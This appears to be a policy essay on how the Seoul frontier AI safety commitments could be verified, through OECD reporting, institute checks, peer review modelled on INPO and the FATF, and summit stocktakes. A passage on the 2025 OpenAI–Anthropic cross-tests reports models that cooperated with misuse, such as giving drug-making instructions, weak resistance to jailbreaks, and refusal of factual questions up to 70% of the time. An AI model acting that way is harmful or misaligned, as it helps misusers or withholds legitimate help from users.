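The OECD launched its questionnaire in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as having 39 questions in seven areas: risk evaluation, risk management and security, transparency reports, governance and incidents, ways to identify AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. The questions follow the G7 code and only partly overlap with the Seoul commitments, so a company can answer all of them without showing that it has kept those commitments.

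The OECD's public list held 60 reports at the end of November 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 25 | 35 |
| Seoul signatories that reported | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cohere |
| Share of the 20 signatories | 25% | 25% |

Fourteen signatories have never filed a report: Meta, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Nvidia, Magic, Mistral AI, Samsung, Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute, G42, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. The Chinese companies appear to be ineligible, since participants must come from an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The fourteen include all eight signatories that had no published safety framework in METR's December 2025 count, so voluntary reporting has so far added nothing about the companies outsiders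 knew least about.

Only 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 filed again in 2026. By the dates on the list, the other nine, including Amazon, had gone more than a year without a new report, and the OECD's rules allow it to remove them from its list of participants after that long. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to file under a revised questionnaire. Only a little over a third had done so by the end of November, and Amazon and Mistral AI were among those that had not. They can still file in time for the OECD's next analysis, because the deadline has moved from 1 September to 15 January 2027, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*.

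The OECD does not review, screen or verify the answers, according to the disclaimer on its public list. A company could describe a safety team that does not exist, and the report would appear on the site as long as the links worked. Under its rules, the OECD can remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but its staff do not look for such cases.

Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed the first 20 reports for the OECD in *How are AI developers managing risks?* (2025). According to the OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, developers of highly capable models reported thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, while watermarking and similar tools were still at the pilot stage in larger firms. Several participants said that filling in the questionnaire had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is the best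 evidence that the scheme changed anything inside a company, though it comes from the companies themselves and concerns coordination more than risk.

Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages, were more critical. They found that most answers "remained high-level and difficult to verify". Companies seldom distinguished between what they already did and what they planned, and they described red-teaming without giving error rates or scores. Some of the developers with the most staff and the closest public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms, often linking instead to documents they had published elsewhere. The answers were vague partly because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which can be fully answered with "yes".

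The organisations also wrote for different readers. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* describes interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants, which identified five audiences for the reports, including international bodies and policymakers. Material written to reassure customers is unlikely to help officials decide whether a model is safe.

The 2026 version fixes some of this. Several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, so a reader can count how many organisations report a practice, and developers answer different questions from companies that only use AI. The OECD also succeeded in attracting smaller businesses. Ministers who met alongside the Delhi summit listed wider participation among their priorities, according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). But attracting smaller businesses has done little for the Seoul commitments, for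 which fourteen reports from the missing signatories would be more useful than a hundred from consultancies and start-ups.

Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, when, and with what result. Participants strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, arguing that it could penalise honesty. The company that admits most would indeed often look worst. But this objection does not apply to verification, because an institute that tests whether statements are true penalises only false ones.

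### A report on the threshold clause

An institute could, for example, verify what signatories report under Clause II of the Seoul commitments, which covers risk thresholds. By METR's count, most signatories have no capability thresholds, so they would have little to report on this clause.

A developer might promise not to release a model that could give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Its report on a new model would start with the exact wording of that threshold, the date the company adopted it and the reasons for choosing that level. It would then describe situations that would exceed the threshold, such as a model correcting a beginner's mistakes in a laboratory procedure. The rest would cover the tests, their results, the people who interpreted them, the safeguards, and the decision to release. The public part would name each test and give its score. Only the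 institute would receive the test questions, because published questions might help an attacker and a company could train a later model on them.

| Statement in the report | Could an institute verify it? |
|---|---|
| "We have not changed this threshold since March." | Yes, by comparing dated versions of the framework |
| "The model scored 41% on our biology test, below our limit of 60%." | Yes, by repeating the test on the same version of the model |
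| "Our experts concluded that the model gives a novice little help." | In part: it could read their notes and form a second opinion |
| "Our safeguards block dangerous requests." | In part: a successful attack would disprove it, but a failed one would not prove it |
| "We would stop development if a model crossed the threshold." | Not in advance, though it could check that someone has the authority to stop |
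| "This threshold is strict enough." | No test could settle this |

Whether an institute can show that a company broke its own framework depends heavily on how the company worded it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that one leading developer's framework used mostly qualitative indicators of risk, with no clear link to particular tests. An institute could confirm every score in a report based on such a framework and still be unable to tell whether the model had exceeded the framework's risk threshold. xAI's benchmark-based thresholds are easier to check, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), xAI also states in its framework that the benefits of release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". The institute could then prove that a model had exceeded a threshold, and xAI could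 still release it without departing from its framework.

An institute cannot settle the last statement in the table because it depends on values as well as evidence. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in a discussion at the Paris summit acknowledged that any threshold involves a judgement about how safe is safe enough. There is also no agreed standard to compare a company's limit with. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote that it was unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. An institute should therefore confine itself to the facts in a report and let governments decide whether a company's limit is too lax.

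### Objections and replies

Companies worry first about trade secrets. Test results can reveal how capable an unreleased model is, and a description of the safeguards may show rivals how the company built them. Splitting the report into a public part and a confidential part addresses most of this concern. Companies can also publish more than they tend to admit, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all filed two public reports with the OECD, though the vagueness of those reports made this easy. Companies would resist a demand for actual scores more strongly, and an institute would need enough technical knowledge to judge whether the information a company wanted to withhold was really a trade secret or just embarrassing.

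The security objection is stronger. A file that explains how to get past a model's safeguards would be valuable to a criminal or a hostile state, and an institute holding such files from 20 companies would be a tempting target. A foreign company may also doubt that a government would use the information only for safety. The simplest precaution is to collect less. Inspectors can examine the most dangerous material on the company's premises and take away only their conclusions, and companies don't need to submit model weights. Some risk remains, which is a reason to keep the confidential part short.

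Companies also complain about **duplicate filings**, now that California and the EU have their own requirements. CeSIA, the French safety organisation, compared the OECD's 2026 questions with the EU rules. It reports in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions touch on something the EU rules cover, and that 58% of these overlaps show strong or partial alignment. Only a little under half of all the questions therefore align at least partly, but companies could still reuse much of their evidence. A summit report could consist of the documents a company has already filed elsewhere, plus answers on the Seoul clauses those documents leave out. It would still add something, because Hiroshima reports are public and EU filings generally are not. Business at OECD, which represents industry, supports reporting that fits with other rules, as long as it remains voluntary.

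The remaining objection comes from people who value the institutes as they are. If institutes in effect become regulators, companies may send lawyers to meetings instead of engineers, and testers could lose the informal access that lets them find problems early. One answer is to divide the work. A body such as the OECD could do the clerical task of recording which reports arrived and which were late, which requires no access to models and little willingness to confront companies. The institute would mark selected factual statements "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "access refused", without giving an overall verdict on the company. This would protect much of its working relationship with developers, but somebody else would then have to decide whether a signatory had kept its promise.

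## Peer review among signatories

In peer review, signatories would examine one another's performance. Companies could review companies, so that engineers from Google and Cohere, for example, would read Microsoft's safety framework and check whether Microsoft had followed it. Alternatively, governments could review governments, with officials from Japan and Kenya, for example, visiting Washington to ask what the United States has done about the eleven American companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Company reviewers would understand the technology better than almost anyone else, but they would be judging a competitor. Government reviewers would have no competing product, but they would learn about the companies only through the government under review.

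### Sketches of both designs

Nobody seems to have published a full plan for peer review of the Seoul commitments. The few existing sketches are mostly about AI regulation in general.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, surveyed 51 experts on 50 safety practices in spring of that year. One practice was an early version of company peer review, in which labs would let researchers from rival labs scrutinise powerful models before release. More than half of the experts agreed with the idea, but it had the third-lowest average support, at 0.7 on a scale from -2 to 2. Independent third-party audits had more support, averaging 1.8. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, is more supportive of labs testing each other's models, but leaves the terms of any formal agreement to later work.

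The most concrete plan comes from the companies. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body similar to FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. One of its planned tasks is to settle how labs should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese summary of the plan. It would also accredit independent auditors and write rules for reporting incidents. The organisers do not expect to include Meta or many developers of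 open models in the first round of evaluations, and some in the industry fear the body will become a barrier to newcomers.

The three companies hoped to launch the group by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That differs greatly from its model, FINRA, which answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and which most brokers who deal with the public have to join. Without a supervisor or compulsory membership, any company could leave the AI group after a bad review.

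Proposals for reviewing governments' compliance usually borrow from other fields. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an organisation that would help countries adopt common AI rules and monitor whether they complied. Its models include the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, and the UN's civil aviation agency. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a suggestion by Heim and colleagues that countries could use FATF-style peer review to coordinate oversight of computing power without a formal treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to compliance audits in aviation and shipping, but warns against simply copying existing institutions.

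Governments would have a motive to take part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that each would want assurance that the others were not undercutting its standards. But it favors a new international agency with its own monitoring, which would be inspection rather than peer review.

### What companies have tried so far

On 21–22 November 2024, less than three months before the Paris deadline, Britain's AI Security Institute and GovAI held a conference on safety frameworks in the San Francisco Bay Area. They invited about 100 people from signatory companies and research organisations. In its call for submissions, the institute encouraged companies to present current or draft frameworks and get feedback on them. The agenda covered most of the Seoul clauses, including who should set risk thresholds and how to tell whether they were adequate. The organisers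 planned to publish most of the submissions.

This peer review resembled an academic workshop. It probably helped companies that were still drafting their frameworks, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether a framework met the Seoul promise, and a company with no draft did not have to explain why.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so they would not interfere with the tests, and both published their findings in late August.

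Anthropic and OpenAI each reported faults in the other's models. OpenAI found that the Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On questions testing whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. So rivals will criticise each other in public, at least when each knows that the other is about to do the same.

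The exercise had two large gaps as a check on promises. The models were already on the market, so no finding could delay a release. Both companies also tested how the models behaved, which gave little evidence of whether either developer had followed its own safety framework. A model can fail a jailbreak test without breaching any threshold, and a well-behaved model can come from a company that ignored its framework. OpenAI warned readers not to draw sweeping conclusions, because each lab knew its own models much better than the other's, but it still wanted labs to "continue to hold each other accountable".

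The Frontier Model Forum is the only standing arrangement of the three. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of them Seoul signatories. In March 2025 every member signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Eleven months later, its *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws. The exchange is confidential, and the update does not name or assess any company that had a problem.

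This discretion makes sense because a company that finds a new way to break its own model will warn its rivals more readily if they can't use the warning against it. If the Forum judged its members, it could lose the information that makes it useful, so it would be better for another body to judge them.

### How nuclear operators review each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The owners of other American nuclear plants realised that one careless operator could ruin the business for everyone, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) by the end of the year. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) presents INPO as a model that AI developers might follow.

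INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes specialists on loan from other operators, who spend about two weeks watching staff at work. INPO then gives the owner a grade and a list of recommendations. It publishes neither, but the chief executives learn how their peers' plants performed when they meet at a closed annual meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing.

INPO relies mainly on embarrassment to get plant owners to improve, but owners also have a financial incentive. They buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, which accepts only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. If an owner still refuses to improve, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can revoke its licence. According to Trout, INPO once got a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed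 by leaking damning information to the commission.

Trout considers INPO an unusually effective case of self-regulation that raised safety across the nuclear industry. Government regulation also tightened sharply after the Three Mile Island accident, so INPO was not the only cause of the improvement. Some scholars argue that such a scheme works only while the industry fears even stricter rules.

AI signatories have weaker versions of these pressures:

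| Pressure on a nuclear operator | Equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| An accident at one plant damages every owner | Similar in principle, since one AI disaster could turn the public against the whole industry |
| A bad inspection raises insurance premiums | Almost none, because most policies exclude or cap catastrophic losses |
| The regulator can revoke a licence | The EU can fine companies, but the American and British institutes have no such power |
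| Chief executives see each other's grades | None yet |

Insurance would be hard to copy. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions, so they could absorb that loss themselves and have little reason to fear a higher premium. Trout therefore suggests that governments may have to make insurance for catastrophic accidents compulsory, ideally through a mutual whose board the AI companies would elect. The mutual could then inspect its members as well as charge them premiums.

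Shared liability alone might not be enough to bring about peer review. From 1975, American law required nuclear operators to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but they owed nothing until one happened. They created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants, only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. On this evidence, AI companies may also wait for their own disaster before they agree to serious mutual inspection.

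The table leaves out a difference in competition. Most American electricity companies in 1979 were regional monopolies, so their engineers could show each other how to run a safer control room without losing customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same people, so sharing safety practices could help a competitor.

### How the Financial Action Task Force reviews states

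The G7 founded the FATF in 1989. It now has about 40 members, and more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to apply its standards, mostly through regional bodies. Its "mutual evaluations" follow a fixed procedure:

1. The members agree on 40 recommendations about the laws and powers each country should have, along with a public method for scoring them.
2. The country under review describes its laws. Assessors from other countries, with help from the FATF's permanent staff, score it on each recommendation.
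3. The assessors visit for two or three weeks. They question ministries, police and banks to find out whether the laws work in practice.
4. The country comments on a draft, outside reviewers check its quality, and the full membership debates the result.
5. The FATF publishes the report, and the country has to report back on its progress.
6. If the problems are serious, the members can put the country on a "grey list" with a plan for fixing them. A separate "black list" calls on other countries to protect themselves against the worst cases.

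The grey list gives the FATF much of its force. Banks check payments from a listed country more closely, and investors become more cautious. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that listing cut the flow of capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Members have also been willing to list one another, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. The United Arab Emirates, home to two Seoul signatories, spent about two years on the list and left in 2024 after tightening its enforcement.

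Large countries have less to fear from a poor review. The FATF's 2016 report on the United States gave it the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not put the country on its grey list.

A similar review of AI policy would first need specific commitments to assess. The FATF has 40 recommendations, whereas the Seoul text gives governments only optional roles. National AI policies often add little that binds companies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines evaluation plans, including new EU testing capacity, a larger Canadian institute and baseline safety tests in Singapore, and finds that none of them creates a duty for AI providers. Assessors visiting Ottawa could confirm that the institute had hired more staff, but they would learn nothing from that about the practices of Cohere, a Canadian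 AI company.

Governments could start by asking only what each of them has done about its own signatories that have no published safety framework. METR's last full count found eight such companies, from the United States, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Of the six governments with signatories based in their countries, only Canada's would have nothing to explain. The US government, for example, would have to say whether any official had ever asked IBM for its framework. The answer might be that nobody had, because the commitment was voluntary, but it would still be useful to have that in a published report.

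The review would also need consequences, and banks don't charge countries more for failing to supervise their AI companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises the possibility that future rules will limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. Such limits would resemble a grey listing, but they would hurt countries that import AI and barely affect the United States, where most of the signatories are based. They would also be harder to enforce. Banks can act on an FATF listing because almost all large payments pass through them, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers can run AI on their own computers without any intermediary.

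### Rivals as judges

Reviewers who expect to be reviewed themselves have a reason to be lenient, and in a small group, companies soon end up reviewing each other. Suppose the six members of the Frontier Model Forum hold annual reviews, with two reviewers for each company and new reviewers every year. Two years would produce 24 reviews, but six companies form only 15 pairs, so at least nine pairs would have reviewed each other. Some mutual reviewing would become unavoidable in the third year with the twelve companies on METR's list, and in the fifth with all 20 signatories. Keeping the same reviewers would avoid this, but they would become too familiar with the company they review.

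Rivals can also be too harsh, particularly towards a newcomer they don't expect to review them later. Having the panel answer factual questions instead of awarding a grade would reduce both problems. A question such as "Did the company run the tests its framework requires before it released this model?" leaves little room for generosity or spite. A neutral chair could write the report, name the reviewers and include any dissent. If a public institute later found a breach that the panel had missed, it could publish its finding, which would damage the reviewers' reputations.

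Peer review could expose trade secrets. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month that the two companies published their joint tests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. It did so over an allegation that OpenAI's programmers had used Claude while building new GPT models, in breach of Anthropic's terms. The two companies avoided some of the risk in their joint tests by using only public models. A panel could similarly work from published frameworks and reports, which would be enough to show that a company had skipped a promised test. If the panel needed confidential evidence, neutral staff could read it and tell the panel only whether it supported the company's account. But the people with the most expertise would then not see the most informative material.

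Competition law sets a firmer limit. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the motive, but they judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits against its harms. Felstead expects most joint testing and incident sharing to pass the second test. The legal risk grows if a panel can hold back a product. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release any model that failed peer review, and Google's and OpenAI's reviewers then failed Anthropic's model, a judge might view the decision as a safety measure or as an attempt by two companies to keep a rival off the market.

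Felstead analyses a scheme by Alaga and Schuett that would replace rival reviewers with a shared outside auditor. Each developer would make a separate agreement with the auditor and promise to pause certain work if a model fails. But if one company's model failed, the others would also have to pause, so a court might still regard the scheme as a limit on output. It is safer for reviewers to report what they found and leave decisions about release to the company or a government.

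Companies could also ask for more legal certainty. Under an American law on joint research, they can register a testing venture, which guarantees that courts will use the more lenient approach and can reduce any damages from triple to actual losses. The federal competition authorities withdrew their old guidelines in December 2024, and Felstead suggests including an explicit safe harbour for safety work in new ones. Congress could also create an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. Guidelines would not stop private lawsuits, and none of these measures would bind the authorities in Brussels or Seoul.

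These difficulties help explain why companies are turning to professional evaluators. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding such work, although doubts remain about the evaluators' independence. Paid evaluators don't compete with their clients, but they may want to be hired again.

Government review avoids much of this. Most of the countries that signed the Seoul ministerial statement have no company on the list, so they could serve as assessors without expecting a review of one of their own companies in return. They would still have trade and security interests to protect, and a small country might hesitate to criticise the United States. The FATF reduces that pressure by using assessors from several countries and having the whole membership debate their report, so that no government has to criticise another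 alone.

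## Taking stock at the next summit

A company can ignore a critical finding from a safety institute or a review panel, because nothing obliges it to respond. The summits could make this harder because they bring ministers, company executives and journalists together every year or so. A host could set aside part of the programme for a stocktake, a scheduled public review of what signatories have done about their earlier promises. This would give the Seoul commitments the public forum they lack. It could also provide a judgement on whether signatories have kept their promises, but only if somebody assesses the evidence beforehand, since otherwise executives would just describe their own progress.

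### From evidence to new targets

A full stocktake would have five steps, starting about six months before the summit:

1. An assessor sends every signatory the same questions. It also collects published frameworks, test results from safety institutes and submissions from researchers.
2. The assessor drafts a short entry on each signatory, with a finding on each commitment and the evidence for it. A signatory that sent nothing still gets an entry.
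3. The signatory has a month to correct mistakes or explain itself. The assessor then publishes its final entry and the reply side by side, at least a few weeks before the summit.
4. At the summit, an executive from each company answers questions in public. At 15 minutes each, 20 companies would take five hours.
5. Each company accepts a new target for every gap, with a date, and the next stocktake opens with that list.

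The reply comes before the session so that nobody spends the 15 minutes arguing about whether a document exists. Here is how entries on the promise to publish a safety framework might look for three signatories, using METR's findings from December 2025:

| Signatory | Finding | Question at the summit | Possible new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Published a draft by the Paris deadline and a final version in August 2025 | Did the company follow the draft in the meantime? | Publish each revision in final form, with the old version beside it |
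| Cohere | Published a framework mostly about risks such as malware and discrimination | Which risks does the company consider severe? | Set a threshold for one severe risk, or explain publicly why none applies |
| IBM | No published framework | Has the company written one? | Publish a framework by a date that the company names in the session |

A real assessor would first check for anything newer. It would also have to settle questions that the Seoul drafters left open, such as whether a draft meets the deadline. Its ruling on xAI would have to apply to every other signatory, so even the first stocktake would make the commitments clearer.

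### What people asked for before Paris

The best-known proposal, *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, came out on GovAI's research blog three weeks before the Paris summit. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues wanted the summit series to become the main global forum for tracking the Seoul commitments, and expected regular public scrutiny to keep companies to their promises. Companies would update attendees on their safety frameworks, and more companies, particularly Chinese ones, would sign the commitments. The institutes would present their latest test results.

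They also thought that "simply locking in previous commitments may be more important than further strengthening them". A new administration was about to take over in Washington, and they feared that asking for too much too quickly would drive participants away. Commitments could be strengthened at later summits, once the politics allowed it.

There is a good case for this order of priorities, because each new set of promises gives companies something fresh to announce and makes the old ones easier to forget. That happened at Delhi, where developers signed new promises and the declaration left out the Seoul ones. But locking in a loosely worded promise achieves very little. Under clause VIII, a company could comply at every summit just by admitting that it involves no outsiders. It would make more sense to lock in the clauses that require something checkable, mainly the framework and its thresholds,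 and rewrite the others.

The GovAI proposal also left out the assessor. Company updates would provide a report and a public forum, but an executive could confidently present a thin framework, and only people who had read the framework would recognize that it was thin.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025) recommended that France collect the signatories' frameworks well before the summit and publish them for scrutiny. It also called for the US government to monitor the main companies' compliance and put pressure on those that fell short. Collecting the frameworks early is a modest request, but it would have given people time to read them. Several companies issued or revised theirs only days before the Paris summit, which left too little time to prepare good questions for the opening session.

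#### The consultation and its report card

France also held a public consultation, which produced the idea of a report card on companies' promises. More than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations took part, but in separate exercises, so the larger number makes the report card look more popular than it was.

The citizens answered an online question between 16 September and 4 November 2024. *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024) reports 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes. People could vote for or against a proposal or stay neutral. The organisers accepted 502 proposals as valid, grouped similar ones together, and picked out 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones. The popular ideas included monitoring the spread of AI and creating a global or European ethics committee, but not a report card on companies.

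That idea came from the experts whom The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, consulted across five continents. Its summary lists an "AI Corporation Commitments Report Card" under shared standards for safe AI. OpenMined, a contributor that develops privacy-preserving ways to evaluate AI, explains in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that companies had made numerous promises at earlier summits, but no mechanism existed to ensure they kept them. OpenMined had suggested several ways to verify the promises without exposing sensitive information, and it credits its submission with inspiring the card.

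Neither organisation specifies in its account who would award the grades, on what scale or when. Whether companies took the card seriously would depend on these details. The Midas Project's grades are already a kind of report card, but companies can dismiss them as one group's opinion. A card that the summit itself commissioned would be harder to dismiss, especially if the chief executive had to listen while someone read it out.

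#### The follow-up survey

The Future Society and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique then tried to find out which ideas mattered most to civil society (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025, *10 AI Governance Priorities*). Sixty-one participants submitted proposals at a side event during the summit, on 11 February 2025, and the organisers condensed these into 15 priorities and then into ten. Between 15 and 25 February, 44 organisations ranked the ten, with ten points for a first place, nine for a second, and so on.

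| Priority | Average score |
|---|---|
| Legally binding "red lines" for certain dangerous AI systems | 7.25 |
| Independent audits, and verification of safety commitments with follow-up and penalties | 6.52 |
| Crisis management and rapid response | 5.98 |
| Whistleblower protection | 5.27 |
| A strong role for civil society | 4.73 |
| Support for the network of safety institutes | 4.36 |
| Regular independent scientific reports | 4.21 |
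| "AI for Good" collaborations | 3.77 |
| Sustainability, equity and labour protections | 3.57 |
| Regular high-level summits modelled on environmental conferences | 3.16 |

Verification came second, which suggests that the report card appealed to respondents. But the item also covered audits and penalties, so it is unclear from the score how many organisations would have supported a stocktake without penalties. The sample was small, and respondents classified themselves as civil society, think tanks or academics.

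The organisations ranked regular summits last, which is more awkward for supporters of a stocktake because it would happen at those summits. Jeanmaire and colleagues caution that a low rank does not mean an idea is unimportant. Perhaps the organisations wanted enforcement and doubted that another big conference would deliver it. Jeanmaire and colleagues nevertheless recommended using India's summit to verify whether signatories had fulfilled their earlier safety commitments, and to report openly on progress and gaps.

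### What outsiders have built instead

The Midas Project's tracker covers only the companies' Seoul commitments. The week after the Delhi summit, Partnership on AI (PAI), a non-profit with more than 150 partner organisations, promised in *Building Momentum* to track past and future commitments across the whole summit series and to state "exactly where we stand on implementation". PAI had made a similar promise after Bletchley, when its representative spoke in *UK AI Safety Summit* of ensuring that participants carried out their commitments with "oversight and rigor".

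On 6 July 2026, during a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, Partnership on AI (2026) announced two projects. The Global AI Progress Hub is an online platform where organisations record their activities, progress and outcomes. An annual report, *Global Responsible AI: Measures of Progress*, will assess the results. The hub will open to the public in spring 2027, at most a few months before the Geneva summit in June.

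Partnership on AI (PAI) has described no procedure for verifying the entries its hub collects. When PAI launched the projects, its chief executive, Rebecca Finlay, said that the field lacked "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. But *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) presents the hub as a place for organisations to share their own actions. PAI reserves judgement for the annual report, whose method and editorial direction come from a working group of partners and outsiders.

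That report may not show whether signatories kept their commitments. According to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*, it will evaluate whether the actions in the hub lead to real-world results. That is worth knowing, but a company's actions can have good results even if it broke its promise to publish a framework. PAI has also organised the hub around its own strategic plan, and intends to add summit outcomes as the hub grows. The hub would need a separate page for each Seoul clause before anyone could use it to check a signatory.

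PAI's origins also raise a question about its independence. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and all five (Facebook as Meta) later signed the Seoul commitments. IBM would make a good test. If it still has no framework by spring, the hub should show that it missed the deadline. If the hub relies on organisations to submit their own entries, readers would more likely find only IBM's successes, or no entry for IBM.

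Partnership on AI (PAI) has used a more suitable method. For its 2026 transparency report, described in its *Public Policy*, PAI reviewed public documents to measure how well 13 organisations reported the effects of their foundation models. The same method would work for the Seoul promises, because PAI could assess a company even if the company sent it nothing.

Governments have long faced outside assessment of this kind at the G7. Each year the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects promises from the previous summit and scores every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and -1 for failure. Its *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), dated 9 June 2025, came out less than a week before the next leaders' meeting and covered a commitment on AI. The group does not need the host's permission to publish, so a reluctant host cannot block the results,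 but no leader has to respond to them. A stocktake could combine this independence with a session in which the signatories have to respond to the findings.

### How countries take stock of their climate promises

The largest precedent is the global stocktake under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Each country sets its own climate target, much as each AI company sets its own risk thresholds, and faces no fine for missing it. To keep pressure on countries, the treaty requires governments to assess their collective progress every five years. They completed the first stocktake in 2023, and the next is due in 2028.

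Governments agreed the procedure in Katowice, Poland, in 2018. It starts with gathering evidence, followed by a technical assessment and then political decisions at the annual climate summit. The evidence includes countries' reports on their own emissions and policies, submissions from UN bodies and non-governmental groups, and assessments by the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel. For the first stocktake, experts and delegates held three rounds of technical discussions between June 2022 and June 2023. Two facilitators, one from the United States and one from South Africa, summarised the results in 17 key findings in September 2023.

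At the Dubai summit in December 2023, governments concluded that they had made significant progress but were not collectively on track. Global emissions would have to fall by 43% between 2019 and 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, but existing national plans would cut them by about 2%. They called on one another to help triple the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and to move away from fossil fuels in energy systems. They also asked for new national plans that took these findings into account.

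Under the Katowice rules, the results of the stocktake must have "no individual Party focus", so the final decision does not single out any country for missing its target. In a separate process, experts review each country's report and other governments can ask questions about it, but the experts are not allowed to judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough.

The record since then is mixed. The next national plans were due on 10 February 2025, which happened to be the day the Paris AI summit opened and the Seoul frameworks fell due. Only 13 of the treaty's 195 parties submitted theirs on time, although many more followed later that year. A scheduled review gave everyone a shared account of the shortfall, but it could not make governments meet a deadline. The rule against singling out countries also did not keep every country in the treaty, since the United States left for the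 second time in January 2026.

### Twenty companies instead of 195 parties

The rule against singling out countries makes some sense for the climate. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so governments can add up their plans, compare the total with the cuts scientists say are needed, and decide later how to divide the shortfall. AI risks don't add up in this way. If 19 companies test their models carefully and one releases a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, the other companies' testing doesn't offset the harm. There is also no agreed figure for total AI risk, comparable to 1.5°C of warming, for measuring the companies' joint effort.

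A stocktake of the Seoul commitments would therefore have to name companies. A collective finding might only repeat what METR has already established, that 12 of the 20 signatories have published a framework. The frameworks are public, so even if the stocktake left out names, a journalist could quickly work out which eight have not published one.

The small number of signatories also makes the work manageable. Climate negotiators needed about two years to assemble and discuss evidence from almost every country. An assessor of the Seoul commitments would check 20 companies against eight clauses, producing 160 findings, many of them short. A small team could produce a draft in a few months if it assessed only whether companies had done what they promised and left governments to judge the strictness of the companies' thresholds.

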